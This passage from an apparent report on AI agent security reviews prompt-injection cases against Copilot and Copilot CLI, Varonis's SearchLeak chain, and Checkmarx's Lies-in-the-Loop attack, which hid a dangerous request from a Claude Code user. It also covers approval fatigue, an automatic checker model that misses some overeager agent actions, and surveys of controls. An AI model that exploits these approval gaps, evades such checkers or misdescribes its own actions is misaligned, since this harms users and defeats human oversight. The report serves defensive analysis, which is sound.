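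Russell objected that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, so Microsoft could not dismiss Copilot's behaviour as a limitation of all language models. That is a good argument that Copilot could be better, but it does not show that the behaviour harmed anyone. Someone who can run commands only in an environment built for running them has not gained much. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, sees little harm in revealing a system prompt unless it contains secrets or the product relies on it to enforce security rules.

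A second Copilot case is harder to dismiss. In *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware*, the security company PromptArmor reported that an indirect injection could make Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, download and run malware on the user's computer "with no user interaction beyond the initial query". GitHub confirmed the finding but called it "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk", and said it might make the feature stricter in future.

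In this attack, a third party harms the person using the agent. Under the published criteria of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, such an attack would seem to deserve a high rating because the attacker acts with another user's permissions. GitHub gave no reason in its reply for judging the risk insignificant. Whether an issue is already known doesn't affect how much damage it can do.

GitHub has acknowledged a related flaw in the same program. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29783* (2026) describes how an attacker who could influence the agent's commands, for instance through a file in a project, could hide one command inside another. The program's safety check would then classify the combined command as read-only and let it run. This flaw may be unrelated to PromptArmor's report.

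Requiring a boundary helps a supplier because engineers can fix a check that failed and test the fix. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, the list would never end, because the National Cyber Security Centre is probably right that no patch will remove the underlying confusion. Microsoft (2025) still lists theft of a user's data and misuse of a user's credentials among the possible results of an indirect injection.

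The supplier of an AI agent decides which security boundaries it has. If a product lets its agent run any command, an attacker's command crosses no boundary, so the least restricted product can have the fewest officially recorded vulnerabilities (CVEs). Customers should not treat a short list of CVEs as a sign of safety. It is more useful to ask the supplier which actions the product is designed to prevent even when an attacker has fooled the model.

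Rejecting small flaws one at a time can also leave the parts of a larger attack in place. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* describes how the security company Varonis combined three weaknesses in Copilot, none very worrying alone, into a way to steal data. Microsoft rated the combination critical and fixed it. Researchers and Microsoft agreed about EchoLeak and SearchLeak. They disagree mainly about behaviour that is not yet part of a complete attack, and about harm to a user who gave the agent wide permissions.

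### What people see when an agent asks

Where a supplier leaves a risk with the customer, the usual remedy is to require human approval before the agent acts. Coding agents typically need approval to run a command that could change something, and consumer agents need it to buy something or send a message. The agencies list system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as actions that may need approval. They insist that designers or operators, not the agent, choose which actions do. Otherwise, a hostile email could cause the agent to treat forwarding bank statements as routine and skip approval.

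Requiring a person to approve every outgoing connection is impractical for an agent that browses the web, because loading a single page can involve dozens of connections. Automatic rules have to handle most of them and leave only the unusual ones for a person to decide.

The person asked to approve an agent's action often sees too little to judge it. A developer may see a command to install a package without seeing the web page that recommended the package or knowing that a stranger registered its name last week. An attacker can also hide part of the request. In 2025 the security company Checkmarx demonstrated this with an attack it called Lies-in-the-Loop. An injection made Claude Code produce so much harmless text that the dangerous part of the request scrolled out of view, and the user approved it without seeing it.

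Suppose an email leads the invoice assistant to try to change a supplier's bank details. If the approval request reads only "Update supplier record?", the clerk has no reason to refuse. A better request would show the old and new account numbers, how long the company has used the old one, and the email that prompted the change. Ordinary software should assemble this information from the payment system, because a model deceived by the email may give a misleading description of its own action.

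Even then, the clerk may not know whether the new account is genuine, so the payment system could require a record of a phone call to the supplier before it accepts the change.

### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of permission requests, one of the few published measurements from real use.

That 93% approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped paying attention, though it is often taken as proof. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who read none of them would approve 100%. Users who refuse 7% are evidently reading some requests, although they may be refusing mainly because the agent has misunderstood the job.

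A more informative measure would be how often people approve requests they should refuse. In the README study by Kao and colleagues, nobody noticed the planted instructions, but the participants were reading a document rather than answering approval requests. The Forum lists the effect of fatigue on human oversight as a question for further research and warns that requests people click through can create an "illusion of oversight".

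Other figures suggest that many people would rather not receive approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each action in advance. This works when the agent writes a bad function, because the user can change it back, but not when it has already sent a password to someone else. Some of the difference between the groups may also reflect who kept using the agent, since people who disliked it probably stopped before they became experienced.

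Experience with USB sticks gives little reason to rely on requests alone. Warnings did not stop people plugging in found sticks, but infections fell after Microsoft changed the AutoRun default. An approval request can also offer an alternative, as a return address did for people who found a stick. The mail assistant could offer to save the message as a draft, and a coding agent could offer to run an unfamiliar program in a sandbox with no network.

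Asking less often may also make each request more noticeable. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in Anthropic's own use. The remaining requests would mostly concern actions that leave the sandbox, which are the ones most worth reading. However, the 84% figure measures only the drop in interruptions, and nobody has shown how much better people judge the requests that remain.

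### Letting software approve

Claude Code's Auto Mode goes further by giving most approval decisions to a second model. Anthropic shows this model the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but removes the agent's explanations and tool results. The second model therefore doesn't directly read text from a hostile web page, or a misled agent's arguments for its own request. The design is similar to separating the planner from the reader, but it is used to approve actions.

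Anthropic tested the checker on ordinary use and on real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the excessive ones. The test included only 52 excessive actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

If 0.4% of harmless actions are refused by mistake, an agent that takes 1,000 of them a day would have about four refused, which few users would find burdensome. Missing one excessive action in six is more serious, but we can't tell whether it is worse than human approval because there is no comparable figure for how many a tired person would miss. Anthropic recommends Auto Mode as safer than running with no permission checks, but does not present it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

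Automatic approval removes fatigue, since a model checks the thousandth request as thoroughly as the first, but it also gives attackers a fixed target to practise against. Most of the cases in Anthropic's test came from overeager agents, which are a different problem from an attacker who designs each action to look innocent, as Johann Rehberger did.

The agencies recommend sorting an agent's actions by their likely impact and by whether anyone can undo them. Software can then approve frequent actions that are easy to reverse, such as editing a file under version control. This leaves people time to check rare actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying a new account, against information from outside the request.

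### How many organisations do this

The available surveys suggest that organisations adopted agents well before they adopted controls for them. Companies that sell identity management paid for both surveys in the table and would benefit from alarming results.

| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI agents: The new attack surface* (2025) | SailPoint | 353 IT professionals with security responsibilities | 82% of organisations used agents; 44% had policies to secure them |
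| *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) | Strata Identity, with the Cloud Security Alliance | 285 IT and security professionals | 21% kept a real-time inventory of agents; 28% could trace an agent's actions to a person in every environment |

In SailPoint's survey, 80% of respondents also said that agents had done something unintended. The figure covers events from opening the wrong file to revealing a password, so it does not measure attacks.

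With 285 respondents, the 21% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Who responded probably matters more, because people who answer a survey about agent security may work at companies unusually worried about it or unusually advanced. A written policy is also easier to report than to enforce. SailPoint asked about policies, while the Cloud Security Alliance asked about specific capabilities, so the gap between 44% and 21% does not show that controls declined.

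Both surveys predate the agencies' May 2026 guidance, so they cannot show whether anyone has followed it. Respondents also could not count agents they did not know about. An employee who connects a personal assistant to a work mailbox does not usually add it to the company's inventory, so some of the 21% may have missed such agents.
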